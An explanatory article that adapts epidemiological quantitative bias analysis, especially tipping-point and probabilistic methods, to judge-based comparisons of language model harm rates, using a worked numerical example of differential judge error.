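# Tipping-point and probabilistic bias analysis for comparing the safety of language models

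## Why can a harm gap reported by an AI judge be an artefact?

Quantitative bias analysis is a group of statistical methods for estimating how far systematic error, as opposed to chance, could explain a result. Epidemiologists developed these methods for studies in which, for example, a faulty diagnostic test classifies healthy people as sick. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst calculates how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. In a probabilistic bias analysis, the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible error rates, draws error rates from that distribution many thousands of times, and corrects the result using each draw.

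These methods suit a common problem in the safety testing of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer wants to know which of two models produces harmful outputs more often. Having experts label thousands of outputs would be expensive, so another language model acts as the judge. The judge makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on one model's outputs than on the other's. Some or all of the reported difference can then come from the judge's errors.

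### From outputs to a judged harm rate

In a typical test, the tester sends the same fixed set of prompts to both models. Another language model, the judge, reads each output, usually alongside the prompt and a written description of what counts as harmful, and labels the output harmful or harmless. A model's judged harm rate is the share of its outputs labelled harmful, and the judged harm gap is one model's rate minus the other's. When the prompts are jailbreaks, which are attacks that aim to get a model past its safety training, researchers report an attack success rate. It is calculated the same way if each attack gets a single attempt.

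Developers publish such comparisons with their new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled those replies for disallowed content. It then compared the results with a matching simulation of GPT-5.5. The rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and the rate of disallowed mental-health responses was 0.02% and 0.03%, respectively.

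The tester wants to know the true harm rate, the share of outputs that are harmful by a reference standard, usually expert judgment. That standard needs to be written down. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that nobody can meaningfully discuss a judge's accuracy until someone has defined the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

Measured harm rates can change greatly with the evaluation method, even when the outputs stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models with harmful requests in languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A crude check for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successful jailbreaks (96.0%), while an AI judge with detailed scoring criteria counted four (2.7%). Of 50 responses reviewed from one of the models, 31 were translations of the request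 back into English, which contain neither a refusal nor help. Smaller changes to the method can also matter. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used a single judge model and found that rewording its instructions changed harm rates by up to 24.2 percentage points. As Nguyen and colleagues note, disagreement between evaluators does not establish which of them is wrong. The tester needs reference labels on individual outputs to determine that.

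### Two kinds of error and one identity

A judge can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. (Many papers quote specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is Youden's J, which Fiedler (2026) proposes as a routine check on judge quality in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, in which case its flags carry no information about harm.

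Every flag falls either on a harmful output or on a harmless one. Harmful outputs attract flags at a rate equal to the sensitivity, and harmless outputs at a rate equal to the false-positive rate. Weighting each by its share of the total gives

judged harm rate = sensitivity × true harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true harm rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this identity from the law of total probability. Collecting terms produces a version that is easier to read:

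judged harm rate = false-positive rate + J × true harm rate.

A model that never produces anything harmful still receives a judged harm rate equal to the judge's false-positive rate. As the true rate rises, the judged rate rises more slowly, because an imperfect judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate (J) is below 1. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge therefore tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the judge overstates true harm rates below about 12%, where false flags outnumber misses, and understates rates above that.

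If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both models, the false-positive rate cancels when the tester subtracts one judged rate from the other. The judged gap then equals the true gap times J, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The judge shrinks the gap, but as long as J is positive, it cannot reverse the gap or create one where none exists.

Differential error removes that guarantee. The term covers any case in which the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate differs between the compared models. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of AI judges that compare successive versions of software agents, separates its effect from the shrinkage. In the terms used here, for models A and B,

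judged gap = J on B × true gap + difference in sensitivity × A's true harm rate + difference in false-positive rate × (1 − A's true harm rate),

where each difference is A's value minus B's. The last two terms do not contain the true gap. They remain when the models are equally safe, and if they are large enough and point the other way, the safer model comes out looking worse. The weights deserve attention as well. In a test where 5% of A's outputs are harmful, one extra percentage point of sensitivity on A adds 0.05 points to the judged gap, while one extra point on the false-positive rate adds 0.95.

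### Equal safety, unequal scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the whole gap is an artefact. Two systems each have a true attack success probability of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the expected attack success rates based on the judge's labels are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second.

Those figures determine the judge's error rates. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 80% accuracy means that sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by 0.6. The judged rate is the average of sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Together, these give a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge is therefore more likely to flag the second system's outputs, whether or not they are harmful.

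A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them, because accuracy adds the two kinds of error together, whereas in a judged rate they offset each other. On the first system, the judge misses harmful outputs that make up 12% of all outputs and wrongly flags harmless ones that make up 8%, so the judged rate is 4 points too low. On the second, the figures are 5% and 15%, so the rate is 10 points too high. The judge is wrong on 20% of outputs in both cases, but its errors raise the second system's rate by 14 points relative to the first's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that the error in a reported difference equals the difference between the two signed errors, where false positives count as positive and misses as negative. Equal values of Youden's J do not prevent this error either, since J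 is 0.6 for both systems here.

Accuracy is an even weaker safeguard when harm is rare. If 5% of a model's outputs are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

Using one judge for both models rules out some mistakes, but the harm gap can still be an artefact. A shared judge helps avoid the problem described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which cautions readers against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards because the company's graders and policies change over time. However, a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are averages over a particular model's outputs, so they depend on those outputs as much as on the judge. One model may decline a request in a single line while another explains at length why the request is dangerous, and a judge can mistake the longer refusal for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case of this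 sort, in which an earlier team of jailbreak researchers found that their judges often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models.

Differential error can also arise without such a quirk of style. Li distinguishes a judge whose errors depend on the model from one whose errors depend only on the task and the true outcome. The second judge treats both models alike on every task, but its average error rates can still differ between them, because the models fail on different tasks and some failures are harder to recognise. Suppose one model's harmful outputs are mostly blunt insults and the other's are mostly subtle errors in medical advice. The judge will probably catch a larger share of the first model's harmful outputs, so its sensitivity will be higher for that model.

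Such differences can be considerable. Crayton measured false-positive rates from 2.6% to 33.3% for one automatic scorer, though the rates were compared across kinds of prompt, not across models.

### The running example: 120 flags against 80

In an invented test, models A and B each produce 2,000 outputs. The judge flags 120 of A's outputs and 80 of B's as harmful, so the judged harm rates are 6% and 4%, and the judged harm gap is 2 percentage points. However, A may not actually be the more harmful model.

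Analysts conventionally start by checking whether chance could have produced the gap, since another 2,000 outputs from each model would yield somewhat different counts. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 2,000, or about 0.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. Because it excludes zero, many reports would call A significantly worse without further checks.

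A more careful tester would correct for the judge's errors. Solving the identity for the true harm rate gives

true harm rate = (judged harm rate − false-positive rate) / J.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two authors who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on both models, so that J is 0.83. A's corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.83, or about 4.8%. B's is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.83, or about 2.4%. In expected numbers of outputs:

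| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 96 | 48 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 82 | 41 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 38 | 39 |
| All flags | 120 | 80 |

The correction makes A look worse. The gap grows from 2.0 to 2.4 points, and the ratio of A's harm rate to B's rises from 1.5 to 2. The ratio rises because false flags make up close to half of B's flags but only a third of A's. Both models have nearly the same number of false flags, since almost all of their outputs are harmless.

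All this assumes that 0.85 and 0.02 hold for both models. If they do not, the 95% interval does not account for the resulting error, because it describes only random error, the variation from drawing one sample of outputs rather than another. Systematic error pushes the result in the same direction in every sample. With ten times as many outputs and the same judged rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.4 points, but any differential error would remain. In the example of Chouldechova and colleagues, more data would only make the tester more certain of a 14-point gap that does not exist. Correcting the interval by dividing its ends by 0.83 widens it to about 0.8 to 4.0 points, but this still makes no allowance for having the judge's error rates wrong.

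The same limit applies to published comparisons. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used a Fisher exact test, which checks whether chance could explain a difference between two proportions, to pick out changes unlikely to be noise. The rise in sexual content was significant at the 0.1 level, without adjustment for the number of categories tested. OpenAI also acknowledged that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours. The rise was 0.02 percentage points, so two additional false flags per 10,000 harmless replies from the new model would have been enough to produce it. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, but a significance test cannot detect labelling errors.

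The tester in the invented example cannot settle the matter by examining the judge's verdicts more closely. Writing the identity once for each model gives two equations with six unknowns: two true harm rates, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. The verdicts supply only the two judged rates. The sensitivities and false-positive rates are bias parameters, quantities that the correction needs but that cannot be determined from the verdicts alone. Expert labels on a sample of outputs can narrow them down, at a cost. Without such labels, the tester can still ask how far the judge's error rates on A and B would have to differ for the true harm gap to be zero, and how plausible such a difference is.

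## What did epidemiologists develop, and what carries over to language models?

Epidemiologists faced the same kind of question in the 1950s. Smokers developed lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke. Critics suggested that some unmeasured characteristic made people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Epidemiologists call such a characteristic a confounder. A larger study would not remove its effect, just as a larger sample of outputs does not remove a judge's errors.

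### From smoking to general methods

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), worked out how strong the confounder would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*). If smoking had no effect and the hidden characteristic caused the whole excess, smokers would have a higher risk only because more of them had the characteristic. Then the ratio of the two groups' risks could not exceed the ratio of the shares who had it, so the characteristic would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it, and 90% would be enough only if people without it never developed lung cancer. Nobody had found or suggested a confounder that strong.

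The argument worked because the association was so large. In the running example, the judged harm rates of 6% and 4% differ by a factor of only 1.5, so a much weaker distortion could explain the difference.

Later work turned this style of argument into general methods. Greenland's *Basic methods for sensitivity analysis of biases* (1996) reviewed calculations for unmeasured confounders, classification errors and biased selection of participants, concentrating on those that need no computer programming. To correct for classification errors, an analyst would assume a sensitivity and a specificity, say 0.9 and 0.8, and calculate what the true counts would be. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* points out that this procedure treats one set of error rates as the right one, so people place as much unwarranted confidence in the corrected result as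 they did in the uncorrected one. In 2005, Fox, Lash and Greenland published an automated method for misclassified yes-or-no variables that draws the error rates from probability distributions instead. Greenland also published models that year that adjust for several biases together.

By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked household electromagnetic fields to childhood leukaemia, with relative risks of around 1.7. Pooled analyses gave intervals of roughly 1.3 to 2.3 and a p-value of 0.0001, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) reports that a probabilistic bias analysis produced much wider intervals, which easily included both no effect and effects too large to fit the disease surveillance data. The evidence for moving the lines was therefore weaker than it had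 seemed from the p-value.

Lash, Fox and Fink's textbook *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data* (2009), which came with free spreadsheets, brought the methods to a wider audience. The textbook's case against merely listing a study's limitations in words is partly that people who start from a known number and adjust it tend to stop too soon. When asked what year George Washington was first elected president, most people start from 1776, the year of independence, and the average answer is 1779. The textbook gives the correct year as 1788. A reader who sees a 2-point harm gap, followed by a remark that the judge is imperfect, may well adjust the gap too little in the same way.

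Few researchers use these methods even now. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, cite a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it. They found 17 software tools for bias analysis, but few that handle misclassified categories. *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, by Fox, Maclehose and Lash, provides adaptable programs for variables with two categories, such as harmful and harmless.

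### Four forms of bias analysis

In their 2014 paper, Lash and colleagues sort bias analysis methods into four forms by how each treats the bias parameters and how many biases it covers.

| Form | Treatment of bias parameters | Output | Includes random error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One fixed value for each | One revised estimate | Usually not |
| Multidimensional | Several values for each, in combination | A range of revised estimates | No |
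| Probabilistic | A probability distribution for each | A distribution of revised estimates | Yes |
| Multiple-bias | Probability distributions for the parameters of several biases | A distribution of estimates revised for all of them | Yes |

The correction already applied to the running example, which gave a single corrected gap of 2.4 percentage points, is a simple analysis.

A multidimensional analysis repeats the correction with other values. If the false-positive rate on model A's outputs is 1%, 2% or 3%, with everything else the same, the corrected gap is 3.5, 2.4 or 1.2 points. The tester learns how strongly the gap depends on that rate, but not which of the three results deserves the most weight. The choice of range is also arbitrary. Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, notes that a broad range includes absurd values, while a narrow one excludes real possibilities.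 When analysts know little about the plausible values, Gerlach-Wood and colleagues suggest a tipping-point analysis instead.

Analysts usually summarise a probabilistic analysis by its median and a 95% simulation interval, the range that holds the middle 95% of the corrected estimates. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues warn that when this interval comes from simulation alone, there is not necessarily a 95% probability that it contains the true value. Greenland accepts that reading it this way is approximate, since it assumes that nobody knew anything beforehand about the effect under study. But he criticises the ordinary confidence interval more severely, because people routinely read it the same way, which requires both that assumption and the much less realistic one that the study has no bias.

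Multiple-bias analysis extends the probabilistic form to several sources of error. A grid of fixed values soon becomes unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. The analyst should correct the biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose. For example, if a tester chooses prompts that poorly represent real use and the judge then mislabels some replies, the tester would correct for the judge's errors before adjusting for the choice of prompts.

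### Antibiotics and infant death

Greenland's chapter gives an example, small enough to work by hand, from a study of sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. In the study, 173 of the 775 mothers whose infants had died reported taking antibiotics during pregnancy, as did 134 of the 797 mothers in a comparison group. The odds ratio, which equals 1 when there is no association, is (173 × 663) / (134 × 602), or 1.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.83. On these figures alone, antibiotics appear to be associated with a higher risk.

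A confounder might account for some of that. For instance, the infection that led a doctor to prescribe the antibiotic might itself have affected the child. Greenland expresses the distortion as a bias factor, which is the observed odds ratio divided by the odds ratio that would remain after adjusting for the confounder. A bias factor of 1.33 would make the adjusted odds ratio 1.42 / 1.33, or 1.07, and a factor of 0.80 would make it 1.78. For illustration, he assigns a 95% probability to the bias factor being between 0.80 and 1.33. This is a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the study's data.

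Working in logarithms turns division by the bias factor into subtraction. If the uncertainty about the bias is independent of the random error, and both follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, their variances add:

- The centre of the prior is (ln 0.80 + ln 1.33) / 2, or 0.03. Subtracting it from ln 1.42 leaves 0.32, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.38.
- The variance from random error is 0.128², or 0.0164, where 0.128 is the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio.
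- A 95% range spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the variance from the bias is ((ln 1.33 − ln 0.80) / 3.92)², or 0.0168.
- The total variance is 0.0332, and its square root is 0.182. The adjusted interval runs from exp(0.32 − 1.96 × 0.182) to exp(0.32 + 1.96 × 0.182), or from 0.96 to 1.97.

The bias contributes about as much uncertainty as chance does, and the interval now includes 1.

A cruder method combines the extremes by dividing the lower confidence limit by the largest bias factor (1.11 / 1.33) and the upper limit by the smallest (1.83 / 0.80). The resulting interval, 0.83 to 2.29, is too wide, because random error and bias must both be extreme and push the estimate the same way to reach either end. If the errors are independent, the chance that both fall in the outermost 2.5% on a given side is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. Half of the time, the two errors point in opposite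 directions and partly cancel. Combining the extremes in effect adds the two standard deviations, 0.128 and 0.130, to get 0.258, but the correct figure for independent errors is 0.182. Under Greenland's assumptions, the crude interval would hold about 99.4% of the probability, not 95%.

Misclassification made a much greater difference. The study relied on mothers' memories, and Greenland ran another analysis that allowed for mistakes in them. Under one of his priors, between 5% and 20% of the comparison mothers who reported no antibiotics had in fact taken some. After 250,000 simulations, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.37 to 3.4, with a median of 1.2. He concluded that the data added little to what the priors already implied. The narrow original interval had depended on assuming that every mother remembered correctly.

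### The same parts in a model comparison

The parts of such a study have counterparts in a comparison of two models.

| Epidemiological study | Comparison of two models |
|---|---|
| A participant | One output, with its prompt |
| Exposure, such as taking a drug | Which model wrote the output |
| True outcome, such as having a disease | Whether the output is harmful by the reference standard |
| Recorded outcome, which may be wrong | The judge's verdict |
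| Difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people | Harm gap |
| Validation study, which checks records against a better measure | Expert labels on a sample of outputs |

The infant-death study differs from this scheme because its uncertain variable was the exposure. The researchers knew which infants had died but not which mothers had really taken antibiotics. In a model comparison, the tester knows which model wrote each output but is unsure which outputs are harmful. The calculation is therefore different, but it still needs a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each group.

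Differential error also has a close parallel in language model evaluation. Greenland notes that the death of a child may prompt a mother to recall more antibiotics, both ones she took and ones she did not. Sensitivity then rises and specificity falls among the bereaved mothers, so the outcome influences the record of the exposure. With an AI judge, the influence runs the other way, because a model's writing style can affect the record of the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly make the link to medical statistics and recommend using existing methods for differential misclassification to obtain more valid attack success rates.

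The shortcut with a single bias factor does not carry over. Greenland warns that for misclassification this factor can depend heavily on how common the misclassified condition is, so a value from one study may be wrong for the next. In the running example, the ratio of the corrected harm rates is 2 and the ratio of the judged rates is 1.5, which gives a bias factor of 1.5/2, or 0.75. If harm were ten times as common, at 48% and 24%, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judged rates would be 41.8% and 21.9%. Their ratio would be 1.9 and the bias factor 0.95. Analysts therefore usually assign priors to sensitivity and specificity instead. These are safer to carry from one setting to another, though they can still change with the outputs being judged.

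### What a tester can do that an epidemiologist cannot

A tester decides which model receives which prompt, which removes most confounding. The tester can give two models identical prompts, whereas mothers who take antibiotics differ in other ways from mothers who do not. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing attack success rates is like running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the new treatment.

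A fair comparison still requires matching test conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate generated 392 responses to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will include at least one harmful response about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mismatch to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Differences in system prompts or sampling settings can also distort a comparison of models.

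Controlled assignment does not protect against labelling errors either. According to the 2009 textbook by Lash and colleagues, p-values lose their usual meaning in randomised trials with classification errors. Similarly, a well-run model comparison mostly removes confounding, the main worry in the smoking debate, but misclassification remains.

Shared prompts also reduce random error. Suppose that in the running example both models received the same 2,000 prompts, and the judge flagged both replies on 60 of them, only A's reply on another 60, and only B's on 20. The standard error of the gap falls from about 0.7 points to 0.4, and the 95% interval narrows to between 1.1 and 2.9 points. Fiedler preserves this pairing when estimating uncertainty by resampling prompts, each with both models' results. With less random error, differential error accounts for a larger share of the total uncertainty.

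Another advantage is that the outputs stay available. An epidemiologist who wants to check an error-prone measurement often has to ask participants for diaries, blood samples or another questionnaire. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and Lash and colleagues (2014) warn that this can bias the validation study itself. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of each model's stored outputs, including those the judge did not flag, and can send it to experts months after the test. The usual methods for combining such a sample with the main data assume that the checked cases are a random sample within each group, which a tester can ensure. Li recommends basing release decisions on this kind of audit of the outputs being compared. The experts' labels may also contain errors, just as the medical records that epidemiologists use to check patients' memories do.

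The tester can also have the judge label the same output several times independently, whereas a bereaved mother cannot give a second account of her pregnancy that is independent of the first. Repeated runs show how often a verdict changes by chance, and Fiedler includes this variation in the uncertainty estimates where repeated runs are available. They do not measure the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate. A judge that mislabels one model's long refusals as compliance will probably do so on every run, and this consistency may make its verdicts look more reliable than they are.

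## How different must the judge's errors be to explain away the gap?

In a tipping-point analysis, the tester does the correction in reverse, assuming a true harm gap, usually zero, and working out which error rates would have produced the judge's verdicts. The tester then compares those rates with any available evidence about the judge.

### The tipping line

Suppose that models A and B are equally harmful, and let π stand for the true harm rate they share. Writing the identity for the judged harm rate once for each model and subtracting B's version from A's gives

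judged gap = difference in sensitivity × π + difference in false-positive rate × (1 − π),

where each difference is A's value minus B's. For any given π, the pairs of differences that satisfy this equation form a straight line on a graph, the tipping line. On the line, judge error accounts for the whole judged gap. If the differences are larger still, A is actually the safer model, despite its higher judged rate. Li gives the exact condition for such a reversal: the combined effect of the two differences must exceed the size of the true gap multiplied by Youden's J on B.

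The example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which two equally vulnerable systems show a 14-point gap, lies on its tipping line. Both differences were 14 points and half the outputs were harmful, so the equation gives 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.14.

In that example, the two kinds of difference count equally because harmful and harmless outputs are equally common. When harm is rare, a difference in false-positive rate matters much more than an equal difference in sensitivity. One percentage point of false-positive rate changes the judged gap as much as (1 − π) / π points of sensitivity, which is 4 points when 20% of outputs are harmful, 19 points when 5% are, and 999 points when 0.1% are. In the last case, a difference in sensitivity has almost no effect on the judged gap, because sensitivity cannot vary by more than 100 points.

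When few outputs are harmful, a small change in the judge's false-positive rate can affect the number of flags as much as a large change in its sensitivity. If 48 of a model's 2,000 outputs are harmful, going from missing them all to catching them all adds at most 48 flags. Each extra percentage point of false-positive rate adds about 20, because the other 1,952 outputs are harmless. Epidemiologists see the same effect when few people in a study have the characteristic of interest. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives the example of a population in which fewer than 10% of people have a certain exposure at work. A measure with low specificity then produces many false positives, which considerably weaken the apparent association with disease.

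When harm is common, by contrast, the judge's sensitivity affects the measured harm rate more than its false-positive rate does. In a jailbreak test where 90% of attacks succeed, a one-percentage-point change in sensitivity shifts the measured rate as much as a nine-point change in false-positive rate.

### Solving for the running example

The judge flagged 6% of A's outputs and 4% of B's. To get a specific tipping point, the tester has to fix some of the judge's four error rates and solve for the others.

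Suppose first that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on B. B's true harm rate is then 2.41%, as in the earlier correction. For A to have the same true rate, the judge's error rates on A must satisfy

0.06 = sensitivity on A × 0.0241 + false-positive rate on A × 0.9759.

If the sensitivity on A is also 0.85, the false-positive rate on A has to be 4.05%. In expected numbers of outputs, the two models then compare as follows:

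| At the tipping point | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 48 | 48 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 41 | 41 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 79 | 39 |
| All flags | 120 | 80 |

If all 40 of A's additional flags were false, the judge would have to wrongly flag A's harmless outputs about twice as often as B's. It would still label about 96% of A's harmless outputs correctly.

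A difference in sensitivity alone cannot close the gap. With the false-positive rate on A at 0.02, the sensitivity on A would have to be 1.68, and no probability can exceed 1. Even if the judge flagged every harmful output from A, the true gap would only shrink from 2.4 points to 1.7.

Suppose instead that the sensitivity of 0.85 and the false-positive rate of 0.02 are correct for A, and let the error rates on B vary. A's true harm rate is then 4.82%, so B would need about 96 harmful outputs to match it. If the false-positive rate on B stays at 0.02, the sensitivity on B must fall to about 0.435, which means the judge would miss more than half of B's harmful outputs. A change in the false-positive rate on B cannot explain the gap by itself, because with a sensitivity of 0.85 the judge would flag about 82 of the 96 harmful outputs, two more than the total number of flags B received.

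### Why the choice of anchor matters

The two calculations seem to disagree. With B as the anchor, a modest change in the false-positive rate would explain away the gap, but no change in sensitivity would. With A as the anchor, only a change in sensitivity would explain it away, and that change would have to be huge. A tester could therefore make the gap look robust by reporting only the second calculation, or fragile by reporting only the first.

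The calculations differ because each anchor implies a different true harm rate. Anchoring on B puts the rate shared by both models at 2.4%, so false alarms on A must explain the gap. Anchoring on A puts it at 4.8%, so missed harm on B must explain the gap. We cannot tell from the judge's verdicts which anchor is right.

With A as the anchor, a false-positive rate of zero on B reduces the gap from 2.4 points to 0.1. If the sensitivity on B also falls from 0.85 to 0.83, the gap disappears. Few decisions would depend on the remaining 0.1 points, so it would be misleading to report that it is "impossible" for false positives on B to explain the result.

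Several other combinations also make the two models equally harmful:

| Error rates that differ | Sensitivity on A | False-positive rate on A | Sensitivity on B | False-positive rate on B | Shared true harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, changed on A only | 0.85 | 4.05% | 0.85 | 2.00% | 2.4% |
| False-positive rates, moved equally from 2% | 0.85 | 3.04% | 0.85 | 0.96% | 3.6% |
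| Both rates on A, with perfect sensitivity | 1.00 | 3.68% | 0.85 | 2.00% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity, changed on B only | 0.85 | 2.00% | 0.435 | 2.00% | 4.8% |
| All four rates | 0.90 | 3.00% | 0.75 | 1.46% | 3.4% |

In the last row, no rate is far from its starting value. A tester who changes one rate at a time would never find this combination.

The required difference in false-positive rates varies much less than the table suggests. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 on both models, the rates must differ by between 2.0 and 2.1 points, whatever their level. This difference is the judged gap divided by (1 − π), and π cannot exceed 4.7% without producing more than 80 flags for B. Anchoring on A failed only because a false-positive rate of 2.0% cannot fall by 2.1 points. For rare harms, the false-positive rates therefore have to differ by about as much as the judged rates do.

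The grid below shows this without favouring either anchor. Each cell gives the corrected gap, A minus B, in percentage points, when the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 on both models.

| False-positive rate on B | 1% on A | 2% on A | 3% on A | 4% on A | 5% on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
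| 3% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The corrected gap is 2.4 points wherever the two false-positive rates are equal, and close to zero wherever A's rate is two points higher. A contour plot shows the same calculation over a continuous range of rates, with each line connecting combinations that give the same corrected gap. The zero-gap line separates the combinations that lead to the conclusion that A is worse from those that lead to the conclusion that B is.

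The grid still holds both sensitivities fixed, so the tester should repeat it with other sensitivities. With sensitivities of 0.90 on A and 0.75 on B, the gap in the cell where both false-positive rates are 2% falls from 2.4 points to 1.8. The false-positive rate on A that eliminates the gap falls from 4.05% to 3.63%.

One weakness of a grid is that it gives every combination equal prominence. Lash and colleagues warn in their 2014 paper on good practice that large tables like this can needlessly highlight implausible combinations. They also point out that an instrument with high sensitivity in one group usually has high sensitivity in another, and that the same applies to specificity. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless outputs probably wrongly flags some of B's too, so the top right corner of the grid deserves less attention than the cells where the two rates are closer.

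Sometimes the subject matter justifies a single anchor. Qian, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, studied reports to the US drug regulator of injuries after an injected treatment. Problems with how the drug was given or used appeared in 12.8% of fracture reports and 20.5% of reports of milder injuries. The researchers suspected that people reporting a dramatic injury might leave out such details, so they varied the figures for fractures and kept those for milder injuries fixed, while acknowledging that other errors were possible. A tester could justify anchoring on B in the same way if, for instance, A wrote unusually long refusals and the judge was known to mistake these for compliance.

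The choice is easier to overlook when an analyst varies both groups according to a fixed rule. In *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, Eriksson (2026) simulated a medical study in which many patients never returned a questionnaire about their health. The apparent benefit of treatment disappeared if the missing treated patients were 7.2 points less healthy than predicted. But Eriksson also made the missing untreated patients less healthy, by a third as much. If their predicted health had been left unchanged, a smaller shift among the missing treated patients would have removed the apparent benefit. Eriksson describes the one-third ratio as illustrative and recommends basing the ratio on the clinical context.

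### Three different targets

A conclusion can change at points other than a gap of zero. Eriksson defines the tipping point as the value at which the estimated effect crosses either zero or a threshold chosen in advance. A tester may also want to know when the result stops being statistically significant. These points can be far apart, so a report should state which one its tipping point refers to.

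The table below keeps the error rates on B at 0.85 and 0.02 and the sensitivity on A at 0.85. It assumes the developer will hold back model A only if its true harm rate is more than 1 point above B's.

| Target | False-positive rate on A | Difference from B | Extra false flags on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the corrected gap touches zero | 2.67% | 0.67 points | 13 |
| The corrected gap falls to 1 point | 3.21% | 1.21 points | 23 |
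| The corrected gap is zero | 4.05% | 2.05 points | 40 |

Thirteen extra false flags among 2,000 outputs are enough to make the difference statistically insignificant. The best estimate would still be that A's true harm rate is 1.6 points higher, but chance could explain that remaining difference.

Of the three targets, only the first depends on the size of the test. If both models had received the same prompts, with the overlap in flags assumed earlier, the interval would be narrower and the false-positive rates would have to differ by about 1.2 points for it to touch zero. With ten times as many outputs in independent samples, the required difference would be about 1.6 points. More data can bring the required difference closer to 2.05 points but not beyond, because a difference of 2.05 points removes the whole gap.

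A decision threshold can also lie above the estimated gap. If the developer would hold back A only when the true gap exceeded 3 points, the corrected gap of 2.4 points would favour release. But if the judge's false-positive rate on A were 1.48%, about half a point lower than on B, the gap would rise above 3 points and the developer would hold A back. Checking only for errors that would shrink the gap would miss this possibility.

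Some conclusions have no tipping point because random error alone rules them out, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose the developer will conclude that A is unacceptable only if the whole 95% interval lies above 1 point. With equal accuracy, the corrected interval starts at about 0.8 points, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

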